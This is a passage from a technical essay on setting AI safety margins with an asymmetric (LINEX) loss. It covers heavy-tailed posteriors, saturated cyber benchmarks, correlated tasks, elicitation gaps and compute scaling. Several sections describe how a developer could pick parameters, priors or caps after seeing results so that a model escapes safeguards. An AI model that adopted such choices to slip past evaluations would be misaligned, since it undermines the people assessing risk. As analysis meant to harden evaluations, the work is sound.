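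For illustration, we treat these figures as a summary of the posterior and simplify it to five possible horizons: 5.3, 8.5, 12, 25 and 66 hours, with probabilities of 5%, 30%, 30%, 30% and 5%. The median is 12 hours and the mean is 17.2. The table shows the LINEX estimates for this posterior on both scales, all converted to hours.

| Scale | a | Growth in harm this implies | LINEX estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
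| Logarithm of hours | Close to 0 | Squared error | 14.1 hours |
| Logarithm of hours | 0.5 | 1.4 times per doubling of the horizon | 15.5 hours |
| Logarithm of hours | 1 | 2 times per doubling | 17.2 hours |
| Logarithm of hours | 2 | 4 times per doubling | 21.7 hours |
| Logarithm of hours | 3 | 8 times per doubling | 27.0 hours |
| Hours | Close to 0 | Squared error | 17.2 hours |
| Hours | 0.01 | 1% per extra hour | 18.2 hours |
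| Hours | 0.05 | 5% per extra hour | 24.9 hours |
| Hours | 0.1 | 11% per extra hour | 37.4 hours |
| Hours | 0.2 | 22% per extra hour | 51.0 hours |
| Hours | 1 | 2.7 times per extra hour | 63.0 hours |

An a of 1 gives an estimate of 17.2 hours on the logarithmic scale and 63 on the raw scale. A loss with no asymmetry also gives 17.2 hours on the raw scale. The base of the logarithm matters too. METR counts in doublings, and an a of 1 per doubling is 1.44 per unit of the natural logarithm, which gives 19 hours. A developer who reused the a of 0.2 from a test scored in points would get 14.6 hours on the logarithmic scale and 51 on the raw one.

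Considering how fast harm would grow with the time horizon helps to rule out some rows. If a is 0.2 per hour, a model with a 66-hour horizon would cause about 49,000 times as much harm as one with a 12-hour horizon. If a is 2 on the logarithmic scale, it would cause about 30 times as much. Neither ratio is based on evidence about time horizons and harm, but the first is hard to believe for any plausible use of software skills.

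The scales also respond differently to an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor. In the reanalysis *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that one possible bias in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If all five horizons in the example were 2.3 times as long, the logarithmic estimate with an a of 2 would also grow by a factor of 2.3, from 21.7 to 50 hours. The raw estimate with an a of 0.05 would almost quadruple, from 24.9 to 93 hours. Evaluators who expect proportional errors therefore have a reason to prefer the logarithmic scale, because its margin stays the same percentage.

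Equal distances on that scale do not always represent equal gains in capability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that tasks become steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of the time humans need increases. They found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. LINEX with a fixed *a* on the logarithmic scale would multiply harm by the same factor for both.

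An evaluator could use Nguyen and Fithian's difficulty scale instead. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, but this doesn't matter for LINEX as long as *a* changes with the unit. But the statistical fit cannot establish that harm grows by a constant factor with each step in difficulty. Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree always means the same warming. Benchmark scores and time horizons measure something related to capability, but they may stretch or compress it.

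LINEX can survive this objection because it only needs a scale on which equal steps multiply harm by the same factor, even if they aren't equal steps in capability. Evaluators could construct such a scale by taking the logarithm of the harm expected at each level of capability. On that scale a is 1 by definition, and comparing d* with T is the same as comparing expected harm with the cost of safeguards. If harm grows with the square of the time horizon, for instance, the result is 21.7 hours however the evaluators scale the axis. But evaluators must know the whole harm curve to do this, and once they do, they could calculate expected harm directly and would hardly need LINEX.

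### Who should set a, and when

A developer's researchers may know best what a model can do, but the asymmetry parameter *a* mostly concerns what happens to other people when the model does it. A regulator or standards body is therefore better placed to set a value of *a* for each type of harm and each scale of measurement, after hearing from the developer and from people who defend hospitals, banks or power grids.

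The choice of *a* may not be independent even if a developer hires an outside evaluator. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic could also redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. This may be a fair reason to hide test results, but it would not justify hiding *a*, because no one could learn how to build a model from it.

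The timing matters as much as the person. For a normal posterior with a mean below the threshold, the developer needs safeguards only if a is at least

2(T − μ)/σ².

Anyone who has seen μ and σ can calculate this value and argue for a slightly lower one. In the second evaluation it is exactly 0.2. With an a of 0.19, the estimate is 59.5 and the developer does not have to apply the safeguards. To defend that change, the developer would only have to claim that ten points of capability multiply harm by 6.7 rather than 7.4, which no expert could refute.

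Evaluators can guard against this by publishing the result of the same formula next to their estimate. In the first evaluation, with a standard deviation of 5, the result is 0.8. Harm would have to grow by a factor of nearly 3,000 over ten points before that model needed safeguards, so readers can see that the decision does not depend on a precise choice of a. In the second evaluation, readers can see that the decision does depend on that choice, and that a better test may be more useful than further argument about a.

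Fixing a in advance is not enough if the developer can still choose the scale or the analysis afterwards. METR (2026) reported in March that its time horizons were becoming more sensitive to such choices as models solved more of its tasks. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Lowering a from 2 to 1 on the logarithmic scale reduces the estimate in the Claude Opus 4.6 example by a similar amount, 21%. A reader who saw only the final number could not tell whether the developer had corrected a mistake or made a convenient choice.

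The regulator will sometimes have good reasons to change a. Better network defences, for example, could make harm grow more slowly with a model's skill. The regulator could then announce the new value before the next round of tests and use it to recalculate earlier estimates. If a model held back under the old value would have been released under the new one, the regulator should have to explain why the evidence about harm supports the change.

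## Heavy tails, bounded scores and zero successes

A LINEX estimate can be unusable even when a, the scale and the procedure are fixed in advance. The formula averages exp(aθ) over the posterior, and that average can be infinite, or finite but almost entirely dependent on capabilities far beyond any the evaluation tested. Both problems come from the shape of the posterior and can arise even when every measurement is sound.

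### When the estimate is infinite

The average E[exp(aθ)] is finite only if the posterior falls fast enough at high capabilities to outweigh the growth of exp(aθ). A normal posterior falls fast enough for every a, because the squared term in its exponent eventually outweighs aθ. Its d* is therefore always finite.

With an exponential tail, the answer depends on a. If the posterior falls like exp(−λθ) at high capabilities, multiplying it by exp(aθ) gives exp((a − λ)θ), which shrinks only if a is smaller than λ. The gamma distribution, which starts at zero and leans to the right, has a tail of this kind. With shape k and rate λ, its LINEX estimate is

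d* = −(k/a) log(1 − a/λ), for a < λ.

A gamma posterior with k = 25 and λ = 0.5 has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, like the second evaluation in the running example.

| a | LINEX estimate, normal posterior | LINEX estimate, gamma posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60 | 63.9 |
| 0.4 | 70 | 100.6 |
| 0.49 | 74.5 | 199.6 |
| 0.5 | 75 | Infinite |

The two posteriors would look identical in a report that gave only means and standard deviations.

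Student's t distribution is worse. It resembles a normal curve in the middle, but its tails fall only as a power of the distance from the centre, roughly as 1/θ^(ν + 1), where ν is the degrees of freedom. An exponential eventually outgrows every power, so the LINEX estimate is infinite for every positive a. The two-action rule would then require safeguards for every model, however burdensome they were.

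### Why ordinary data lead to Student's t

Suppose evaluators take n independent measurements with normal errors and estimate the unknown variance from the same data. With the usual uninformative prior, the posterior for θ is a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It is centred on the sample mean, and its scale is the sample standard deviation divided by √n.

The heavy tails come from uncertainty about the variance. If the variance were known to be v, the posterior would be normal and the exponential average would contain the factor exp(a²v/(2n)). Since v is unknown, the evaluators must average this factor over all possible values of v. The factor grows exponentially in v, but the posterior probability of a large v falls only as a power of v, so the average is infinite.

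Simulation can hide an infinite expectation, because the average of any finite number of simulated draws is finite. Van Niekerk and Bekker, in *Bayesian Estimators of the Location Parameter of the Normal Distribution*, write the LINEX estimate in terms of the t distribution's moment generating function, describe the value of that function as unknown, and estimate it by simulation, although the value is infinite.

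Five measurements with a mean of 50 and a standard error of 5 give a t posterior with 4 degrees of freedom. With a = 0.2, the simulated LINEX estimate would typically be roughly 75 with 10,000 draws and roughly 210 with a million, because more draws reach further into the tail. An evaluator who ran only the smaller simulation would have no obvious sign that the estimate depends on the number of draws.

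Cain and Janssen also derived a t distribution when they predicted house prices. It had 141 degrees of freedom, or 123 with a less informative prior, and they used the normal formula because these numbers are large. That reason is incomplete, because the exact LINEX prediction is infinite with 141 degrees of freedom, just as it is with 4.

Using the normal curve is harmless in their case. Their loss penalises overestimates exponentially, so the tail that could cause problems is the one at low prices. For the typical house, the contributions to the exponential average shrink as the price falls and start growing again only at about minus $6.6 million, but sale prices can't be negative. If the distribution stops at zero, using the normal curve changes the $740 adjustment by less than ten cents.

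Many degrees of freedom, a mild asymmetry (aσ is 0.18) and a natural limit on prices protect them. The evaluators with five measurements have none of these. In their posterior, the contributions start growing again at a capability of 70, just 20 points above the mean.

### Cutting off the tail

The obvious fix is to exclude capabilities above some limit and rescale the rest of the posterior. The table shows the results for the five measurements, still with a = 0.2.

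| Highest capability allowed | Chance of a higher capability before the cut | LINEX estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 in 124 | 53.8 |
| 80 | 1 in 515 | 55.4 |
| 100 | 1 in 3,600 | 59.9 |
| 150 | 1 in 54,000 | 89.0 |
| 200 | 1 in 270,000 | 128.3 |
| No limit | | Infinite |

With a threshold of 60, the developer can release the model without extra safeguards if the limit is 100, but a limit of 150 puts the estimate 29 points over the threshold. Five measurements that average 50 provide almost no evidence about which limit is right. Even with the limit at 100, about 60% of the exponential average comes from capabilities between 80 and 100, which together have a probability of only 1 in 600. Publishing that percentage next to the estimate would warn readers that it depends mostly on the tail.

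A subtler repair changes the prior for the variance. Fabrizi and Trivisano, in *Hierarchical Bayes Analysis of the Log-normal Distribution*, face the same infinite averages when they analyse the logarithm of a quantity and then convert the results back. They show that two popular choices, an inverse gamma prior for the variance and a flat prior for the standard deviation, leave the mean of the original quantity without a finite estimate under squared error. Their alternative makes large variances much less probable, with a density that falls roughly like exp(−γ²v/2). Applied to the LINEX estimate of a mean from n measurements, their condition for a finite answer is

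γ² > a²/n.

For five measurements and a = 0.2, γ must exceed about 0.09 to make the estimate finite. However, Fabrizi and Trivisano warn that their estimates are sensitive to the prior's parameters. In choosing γ, an evaluator assumes how improbable a very noisy test is, and five measurements are hardly enough to check that assumption.

More data about the noise would help, and it need not come from the new model. Suppose thirty earlier evaluations used five measurements each and had the same error variance. Each would contribute 4 degrees of freedom, for a total of 120. With a standard error of 5, contributions to the exponential average would not start growing again until 600 points above the mean, and any sensible limit would give almost the same estimate as the normal formula. However, results for a new model may be noisier than those for old ones, for example if it solves hard tasks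 only occasionally.

### Zero successes in ten trials

Many evaluations count successes, so the unknown quantity is the probability p that the model succeeds. Because p lies between 0 and 1, exp(ap) cannot exceed exp(a), so the LINEX estimate is always finite.

As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, set out, an evaluator who starts with a uniform prior and sees k successes in n independent trials ends up with a beta distribution whose parameters are α = 1 + k and β = 1 + n − k. For any beta posterior, the exponential average is

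E[exp(ap)] = 1 + [α/(α + β)]a + [α(α + 1)/((α + β)(α + β + 1))]a²/2! + …

The fraction in each term is the previous fraction multiplied by the next factor in the pattern. The sum is available in mathematical software as the confluent hypergeometric function, and putting it into the usual formula gives the exact LINEX estimate.

Evaluators often use a shortcut instead, calculating the standard error of the observed success rate p̂ as √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. If a model fails all ten trials, p̂ and its standard error are both 0. The safety margin disappears and the estimate is 0 however large a is, as if ten failures proved that the model can never succeed.

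Bowyer and colleagues note that error bars also collapse when a model gets everything right, and they show the collapse on a real benchmark of 20 questions. The shortcut is unreliable in less extreme cases too. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time. Specialised tests are expensive to build and often have only tens or hundreds of questions. For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the beta posterior or a better interval formula.

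With a uniform prior, zero successes in ten trials gives α = 1 and β = 11, so the posterior mean is 1/12, or 0.083. Suppose a is 10, so that every ten percentage points of success multiply harm by e. The exponential average is then 3.67, and the LINEX estimate is 0.13. The normal formula with the beta posterior's variance would give only 0.113, because it ignores the posterior's long right tail.

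But with so few trials, the estimate also depends on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, puts more weight on success rates near 0 and 1. A beta prior with both parameters equal to 2 puts more weight on rates near 0.5, which might suit a task that similar models often solve.

| Prior (α, β) | Posterior mean after 0 of 10 | LINEX estimate after 0 of 10 | LINEX estimate after 0 of 100 |
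|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys (0.5, 0.5) | 0.045 | 0.078 | 0.005 |
| Uniform (1, 1) | 0.083 | 0.130 | 0.010 |
| Favouring middling rates (2, 2) | 0.143 | 0.199 | 0.020 |

After ten failures, the highest estimate is 12 percentage points above the lowest, so a developer with a threshold of 10% or 15% could pick a prior that gives the answer it wants. After a hundred failures, the gap is 1.5 points, which rarely matters if the threshold is well above 2%. But it could change the conclusion if even a 1% success rate would be dangerous, as it might be for an attack that criminals can repeat cheaply.

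Gemini 3 Pro's results on cyber challenges, mentioned at the start, include a real case of zero successes. The model solved none of the 13 challenges in the newer set and 11 of the 12 in the older set. With a uniform prior and a = 10, the LINEX estimates are 0.10 and 0.89 respectively. Both calculations are correct, but each estimates only the model's chance of solving tasks like those in its set. Estimating the model's capability also requires accounting for how hard the tasks are.

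### Perfect scores and saturated tests

A test is saturated when models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 35 hacking challenges from Cybench, a public benchmark, and the model solved every challenge in all ten attempts. If those 350 attempts were independent, a uniform prior would give a mean success rate of 99.7% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The safety margin would be negligible, and Claude Opus 4.6, which also scored 100%, would get almost the same estimate.

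Harder tests show how different the two models are. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitGym, a set of 898 known software flaws that models have to turn into working attacks. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative enough about the most advanced models. Cheng and colleagues add that no public benchmark for writing such attacks was hard enough to measure Mythos Preview when Anthropic released it.

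A worked example shows how a precise score can go with a very uncertain capability. Take a test of 20 independent, equally hard tasks, and use the logistic curve from the earlier discussion of multistep attacks with a steepness s of 0.1. Suppose that a model with a capability of 40 solves half the tasks. The capability is then

θ = 40 + 10 log(p/(1 − p)).

With a uniform prior for p, the LINEX estimate of θ is finite only if β is greater than a/s. For a = 0.2, this ratio is 2. Since β is one plus the number of failures, the estimate is then finite only if the model fails at least twice.

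| Tasks solved out of 20 | Standard deviation of success rate | Standard deviation of capability | LINEX estimate of capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.4 percentage points | 4.4 points | 41.9 |
| 15 | 9.3 percentage points | 5.0 points | 53.1 |
| 18 | 7.2 percentage points | 6.7 points | 66.2 |
| 20 | 4.3 percentage points | 13.0 points | Infinite |

As the score approaches the maximum, the capability becomes less certain, even though the success rate becomes more certain. A model with a capability of 90 would solve over 99% of these tasks, and one with a capability of 140 would solve practically all of them, so a perfect score hardly distinguishes the two. More tasks of the same difficulty wouldn't help, because only failures limit the capability from above. Even after a thousand successes and no failures, β would still be 1 and the estimate would still be infinite.

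The infinite estimate comes from the prior. A uniform prior for p implies an exponential tail for θ, and successes cannot make that tail thinner. Evaluators could instead choose a normal prior for θ, which always gives a finite estimate. If that prior is centred on 50, the LINEX estimate after a perfect score is 71 when the prior's standard deviation is 10, and 100 when it is 20. If the model had solved only half the tasks, the two estimates would be about one point apart.

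Evaluators who use a capability scale can see this uncertainty in their results. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* includes a chart of cyber time horizons from the UK AI Security Institute. The chart's wide uncertainty ranges for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 indicate that these models had saturated the institute's tasks.

When a test cannot put an upper bound on a capability, the bound has to come from other evidence. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated by the time of Opus 4.6. The company therefore based its conclusion that the model could not easily replace entry-level researchers mainly on a survey of 16 employees. People who use a model every day may judge it well, but a LINEX margin built on their answers would mostly reflect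 how much they disagree, and their employer has an interest in the result. Evaluators who use such judgments should record them as a prior before testing and show how the estimate changes under a more pessimistic prior.

An infinite estimate after a perfect score doesn't mean the model is dangerous. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* makes the same point, that a saturated benchmark removes one argument that a model is safe but doesn't prove that it is unsafe. If the tasks were easy, the sensible response is to run a harder test. ExploitGym, for example, is informative about Mythos Preview because the model failed most of the tasks. Until a harder test exists, the developer can restrict access to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

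### Changing the loss function

Statisticians have also proposed loss functions that avoid extreme estimates. Mozgunov, Jaki and Gasparini (2017), in *Loss Functions in Restricted Parameter Spaces and Their Bayesian Applications*, argue that an estimate at the very edge of the possible range should incur an infinite penalty. One of their examples is a drug against an outbreak, where overestimating the chance that patients respond could cost many lives. For a success rate, their loss is

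(d − p)²/(d(1 − d)).

After zero successes in ten trials with a uniform prior, this loss gives an estimate of 0.110, compared with a posterior mean of 0.083, so it adds some caution where the usual shortcut adds none. After ten successes in ten trials, however, it gives 0.890, below the posterior mean of 0.917. The loss pushes estimates away from both ends of the range, which makes the most capable models look weaker.

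Bounded losses limit the penalty for any mistake. Pettit and Islam (2013), in *Bayesian sample size determination for the bounded linex loss function*, note that LINEX requires a posterior with a moment generating function, while a bounded version called blinex can always be calculated, though their own use of it needed simulation. If L is the LINEX loss and C is the cap, the blinex loss is

L/(1 + L/C).

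This bounded loss is close to L when L is small and approaches C when L is large, so its expected value is finite even under a t posterior.

The cap removes much of the penalty for a catastrophic underestimate, and that penalty was the reason for using LINEX. In the earlier example with capabilities of 40, 50 and 75, the LINEX estimate was 67 for an a of 0.2. With b = 1, a cap of 50 barely changes that estimate, and a cap of 15 gives 68. With a cap of 10, the best estimate drops to 47, which is below the posterior mean of 50.

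The drop is so sudden because, with a cap of 10, underestimating a capability of 75 by 25 points gives a loss of 9.3, and underestimating it by 35 gives 9.9. Raising the estimate a little therefore hardly reduces the loss. Raising it a lot would, but would also cause large overestimates in the 80% of cases where the capability is 40 or 50. The evaluators minimize their expected loss by ignoring the dangerous possibility and estimating the other two well. A developer could get this result by choosing a cap that looks like a technical detail.

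The reflected normal loss, which Fred Spiring proposed in 1993 and van Niekerk and Bekker also study, is bounded too. It is an upside-down bell curve:

C[1 − exp(−(θ − d)²/(2w²))],

where w sets how quickly the loss approaches its cap. It treats underestimates and overestimates alike. With w = 10, the same posterior gives an estimate of about 43, so this loss avoids infinite estimates by abandoning the asymmetry altogether.

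A developer choosing between two actions can cap harm without changing the posterior, as in the earlier example. With the same harm curve, which reaches K at a capability of 60, the five measurements give an expected harm of 0.50K if harm stops growing at a capability of 80, so the safeguards aren't worth their cost. If harm stops growing at 100 instead, expected harm is 1.8K and the safeguards are worth their cost.

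The decision is still sensitive to the ceiling on harm, but experts can estimate that ceiling from how many targets attackers could reach, how much each target could lose and how quickly defenders would respond. They have much less evidence for estimating the highest capability a model could possibly have.

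## Misjudged uncertainty and errors the evaluation does not show

A finite LINEX estimate can still be badly wrong. Evaluators may misjudge σ or calculate the exponential average from too few values. Their tests may also miss part of what the model can do, and the results do not show this.

### When the standard deviation is wrong

The margin grows with the square of σ, so an error in σ produces a proportionally larger error in the margin. In the running example, a is 0.2, the posterior mean is 50 and the threshold T is 60. Suppose the evaluators believe σ is 5 when it should be 10. They add 2.5 points, declare 52.5 and release the model without extra safeguards. The correct margin is four times as large, which gives an estimate of 60. The evaluators calculated an expected harm of 0.22K, where K is the cost of the safeguards, but the correct figure is K.

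Overestimating σ raises the expected LINEX loss less than underestimating it does. With b = 1, adding only 2.5 points when σ is 10 raises the expected loss from its minimum of 2 to 3.98, an increase of 1.98. Adding ten points when σ is 5 raises it by 0.72, as shown in the earlier comparison with a constant margin.

Evaluators often estimate σ from the same measurements that give them the mean. With n independent normal measurements, the estimated variance has a relative standard error of

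√(2/(n − 1)).

With ten measurements, the estimated variance has a relative error of √(2/9), or 47%, and so does the margin, because it is proportional to the variance. The table shows how much a margin that should be ten points would vary from one set of measurements to another.

| Measurements | Relative standard error of the margin | Range of calculated margins in 90% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 1.8 to 23.7 points |
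| 10 | 47% | 3.7 to 18.8 points |
| 30 | 26% | 6.1 to 14.7 points |
| 100 | 14% | 7.8 to 12.4 points |

With ten measurements and a mean of 50, the LINEX estimate could easily be 54 or 69 when it should be 60. It is slightly more likely to be too low than too high. The calculated margin is ten points on average, but a few very large values pull up that average, so the margin falls short of ten points 56% of the time.

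The exact estimate is infinite when the variance is unknown and the usual uninformative prior applies. These evaluators avoid that by putting the estimated variance into the normal formula, which works quite well on average. With ten measurements, a true σ of 10 and b = 1, the expected loss is 2.41, compared with 2 if they knew σ and 6.39 if they added no margin. This agrees with Zellner's result for forecasts with an estimated variance. But a developer deciding about one model gets only one of the margins in the table, and cannot tell whether a margin of 4 or 19 points is justified.

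### Tasks that fail together

More measurements help only if each one adds information. Suppose evaluators have n results in groups of m, such as m runs of the same task, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the mean is then

(s²/n)[1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where s is the standard deviation of a single result. The formula for independent results leaves out the part in brackets, which comes from the covariances between results in the same group.

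The first evaluation in the running example could consist of sixteen results with an s of 20, which gives a σ of 5 if the results are independent. Now suppose they are four runs on each of four tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 within each task, σ² is 2.5 times as large, so σ is 7.9 and the margin should be 6.25 points instead of 2.5. If all four runs on a task give the same result, the evaluators effectively have only four independent measurements, and the margin should be 10 points.

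To solve this, the evaluators would have to write new tasks rather than run the same four more often. With a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited runs leave a variance of 50 and a margin of five points, because the evaluators still know how the model performs on only four tasks.

METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, come from about 230 tasks in roughly 80 families. A family contains up to 20 similar tasks, and a model typically attempts each task eight times. METR calculates its error bars by repeatedly sampling families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refitting the horizon each time. This keeps eight attempts at one task from counting as eight independent pieces of evidence.

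The resulting intervals are wide. In January, METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The post says that many people overstate the precision of such figures, and its author had no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. If we treat the interval as normal on the logarithmic scale, σ is about 0.62. With an a of 2, meaning that harm grows with the square of the horizon, the LINEX estimate is 7.0 hours, 46% above the central figure. METR's error bars for earlier models were typically a factor of two in each direction, and the same a would have added only 13%.

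Even these intervals leave out some uncertainty, because METR treats the time people need for each task as known. Yet it estimates that one in five individual attempts by skilled people is off by more than a factor of about three. ErnestScribbler found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. If σ grows by 14%, the margin on the logarithmic scale grows by 30%, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 rises from 7.0 to 7.9 hours.

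The choice of tasks matters more. When METR excluded the tasks whose contents are public, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7. The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five research tasks on which the model did unusually well. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can change the estimate.

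### Averaging too few draws

When a posterior has no convenient formula, evaluators can draw N values of θ from it at random and replace the exponential average with the average over the draws:

d̂ = (1/a) log[(exp(aθ₁) + … + exp(aθ_N))/N].

The average inside the brackets is unbiased, but because the function is concave, the logarithm falls more when the average is too low than it rises when the average is too high by the same amount. By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of d̂ is therefore below d*.

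For example, in the earlier posterior, capabilities of 40, 50 and 75 have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the exact LINEX estimate is 67. Five random draws contain no 75 about a third of the time (0.8⁵), and the estimate is then at most 50. If 75 appears once, the estimate is 67, and if it appears twice, about 70. The average over all possible samples is about 61, because missing the 75 lowers the estimate more than drawing it extra times raises it.

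In the study of entropic risk by Sadana and colleagues, an insurer has to set a premium from past losses. The losses follow a gamma distribution with a shape of 10 and a scale of 0.24, so their mean is 2.4. The study draws samples of 50, 100, 200 or 500 losses, repeats this 10,000 times and compares the estimates with the exact premium,

−(10/α) log(1 − 0.24α),

where α is the insurer's risk aversion and plays the role of a. The exact premium is 2.56 when α is 0.5 and 3.27 when it is 2. The more risk-averse insurers significantly underestimated it, even with 500 losses.

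When α is 2, half of the exponential average comes from the largest 1.1% of losses. A sample of 50 has a 57% chance of containing none of these losses. A sample of 500 contains five or six on average, which is still too few to show how large such losses can get.

Sadana and colleagues correct the risk estimate by measuring its bias on artificial data. They fit a distribution to the observed losses and calculate its exact risk. They then draw many new samples of the original size from the fitted distribution, estimate the risk from each, and add the median shortfall to the original estimate. The correction depends on the fit, and an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit still left it too small because it gave too little weight to the tail. They therefore propose two other ways to fit the distribution. One reproduces how the risk estimates vary between subsets of the data, and the other matches the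 largest loss in each subset.

In a test on a choice between three projects, with samples of 10,000 losses and an α of 3, standard methods significantly underestimated the risk of the two riskier projects. Matching the variation between subsets removed much of the bias, while matching the largest losses gave estimates that were too high. Leave-one-out cross-validation, one of the standard methods, gave estimates that were too high on average but too low in more than 75% of the samples, because a few enormous overestimates outweighed many moderate underestimates. A developer using such an estimator would usually be less cautious than intended.

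In an AI evaluation, the problem arises when evaluators have few posterior draws or when aσ is large. With a normal posterior, half of the exponential average comes from capabilities above μ + aσ². If μ is 50, σ is 20 and a is 0.2, that point is 130, and 10,000 draws have only a 27% chance of including any value above it. Evaluators can avoid the problem here by using the formula μ + aσ²/2, which needs no draws. With other posteriors, they can usually take millions of draws or calculate the average numerically.

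A more serious mistake would be to treat the scores on individual tasks as draws of the model's capability. The sixteen independent results have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, but this spread mostly reflects differences between tasks and does not shrink as evaluators add more. Averaging exp(aθ) over the scores would target 50 + 0.2 × 400/2 = 90, when the correct figure is 52.5. With only sixteen scores, the result would usually be well below 90, but only because the small sample introduces a second error that partly offsets the first. Averaging over tasks makes sense if capability varies between the settings in which people will use the model and the tasks are a random sample of those settings. Even then, sixteen tasks are far too few to estimate the average of such a steep exponential.

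### What testing misses

The elicitation gap, δ, is the difference between what a model did in testing and what it can do with better prompting, tools or training, or a larger computing budget.

If every value in the posterior is δ points too low, the exponential average is too low by a factor of exp(aδ), and d* is too low by exactly δ. Suppose the posterior from the first evaluation, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, is ten points too low. Its LINEX estimate is 52.5 but should be 62.5. Expected harm is about 1.65K, so the model should have had safeguards.

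Evaluators cannot detect the gap by changing a, because the data would look the same without it. They could reach 62.5 by raising a from 0.2 to 1, but only if they already knew about the missing ten points. The higher value would also mean that each additional point of capability multiplies harm by 2.7, and it would distort every other estimate.

Additional tests of the same kind make this worse in one respect. If the second evaluation, with a standard deviation of 10, also missed ten points, its estimate of 60 would still lead the developer to apply safeguards. Quadrupling the number of tasks could reduce σ to 5 and the estimate to 52.5. The developer would then release the model without safeguards, which is a worse decision even though the data are better.

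The evaluators can put the gap into the model explicitly. If θ is the sum of the capability they measured and an independent gap δ, the exponential average splits into two factors, and the LINEX estimate rises by

(1/a) log E[exp(aδ)].

Suppose they believe there is a 60% chance of no gap, a 30% chance of a five-point gap and a 10% chance of a 20-point gap. The mean gap is 3.5 points. With a = 0.2, the exponential average is

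0.6 + 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.1 × 54.6 = 6.88,

so the allowance is log(6.88)/0.2, or 9.6 points. The first evaluation's estimate rises from 52.5 to 62.1, and the model needs safeguards. Almost four-fifths of the average comes from the 10% chance of a large gap. If that chance were 5%, with the difference going to no gap, the allowance would be 7.2 points and the estimate 59.7, just below the threshold. The decision therefore turns on whether the evaluators believe in a one-in-ten or a one-in-twenty chance of having missed something big.

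The distribution may include negative gaps, since systematic errors can also make a model look too capable. METR thinks that correcting for noisy estimates of how long people need for the longest tasks might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis makes a different correction, for people's failed attempts, which raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Either correction would shift the whole posterior without changing its apparent precision much, though neither is an elicitation gap.

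### How large the gaps are

Researchers have measured the computing budget's part of the gap best. Evaluators usually limit the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes during a task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular gave models much larger budgets on their private hacking tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models released since November 2025 could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

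At the higher computing limit, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which many criminals could afford. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points, so there was no obvious point at which to stop raising it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this holds in other fields. The researchers gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 larger budgets and let them submit answers repeatedly. In half of the attempts, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct. The table shows the average gain beyond the budget that published evaluations typically use.

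| Benchmark | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
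| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains for mathematics and expert questions varied widely between models, and the mathematics set had only 12 tasks. The typical budgets for the two software benchmarks were already large. The medical scores stopped improving almost at once, so a developer cannot simply apply the same allowance to every test.

For hacking, McFadyen and colleagues used data that AISI had collected earlier. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. On the simulated 32-step network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

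AISI illustrates the possible consequences with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. On the logistic capability scale used earlier, where a tenfold increase in the odds adds 23 points, these success rates are 21 points apart, compared with margins of 2.5 and 10 points in the running example.

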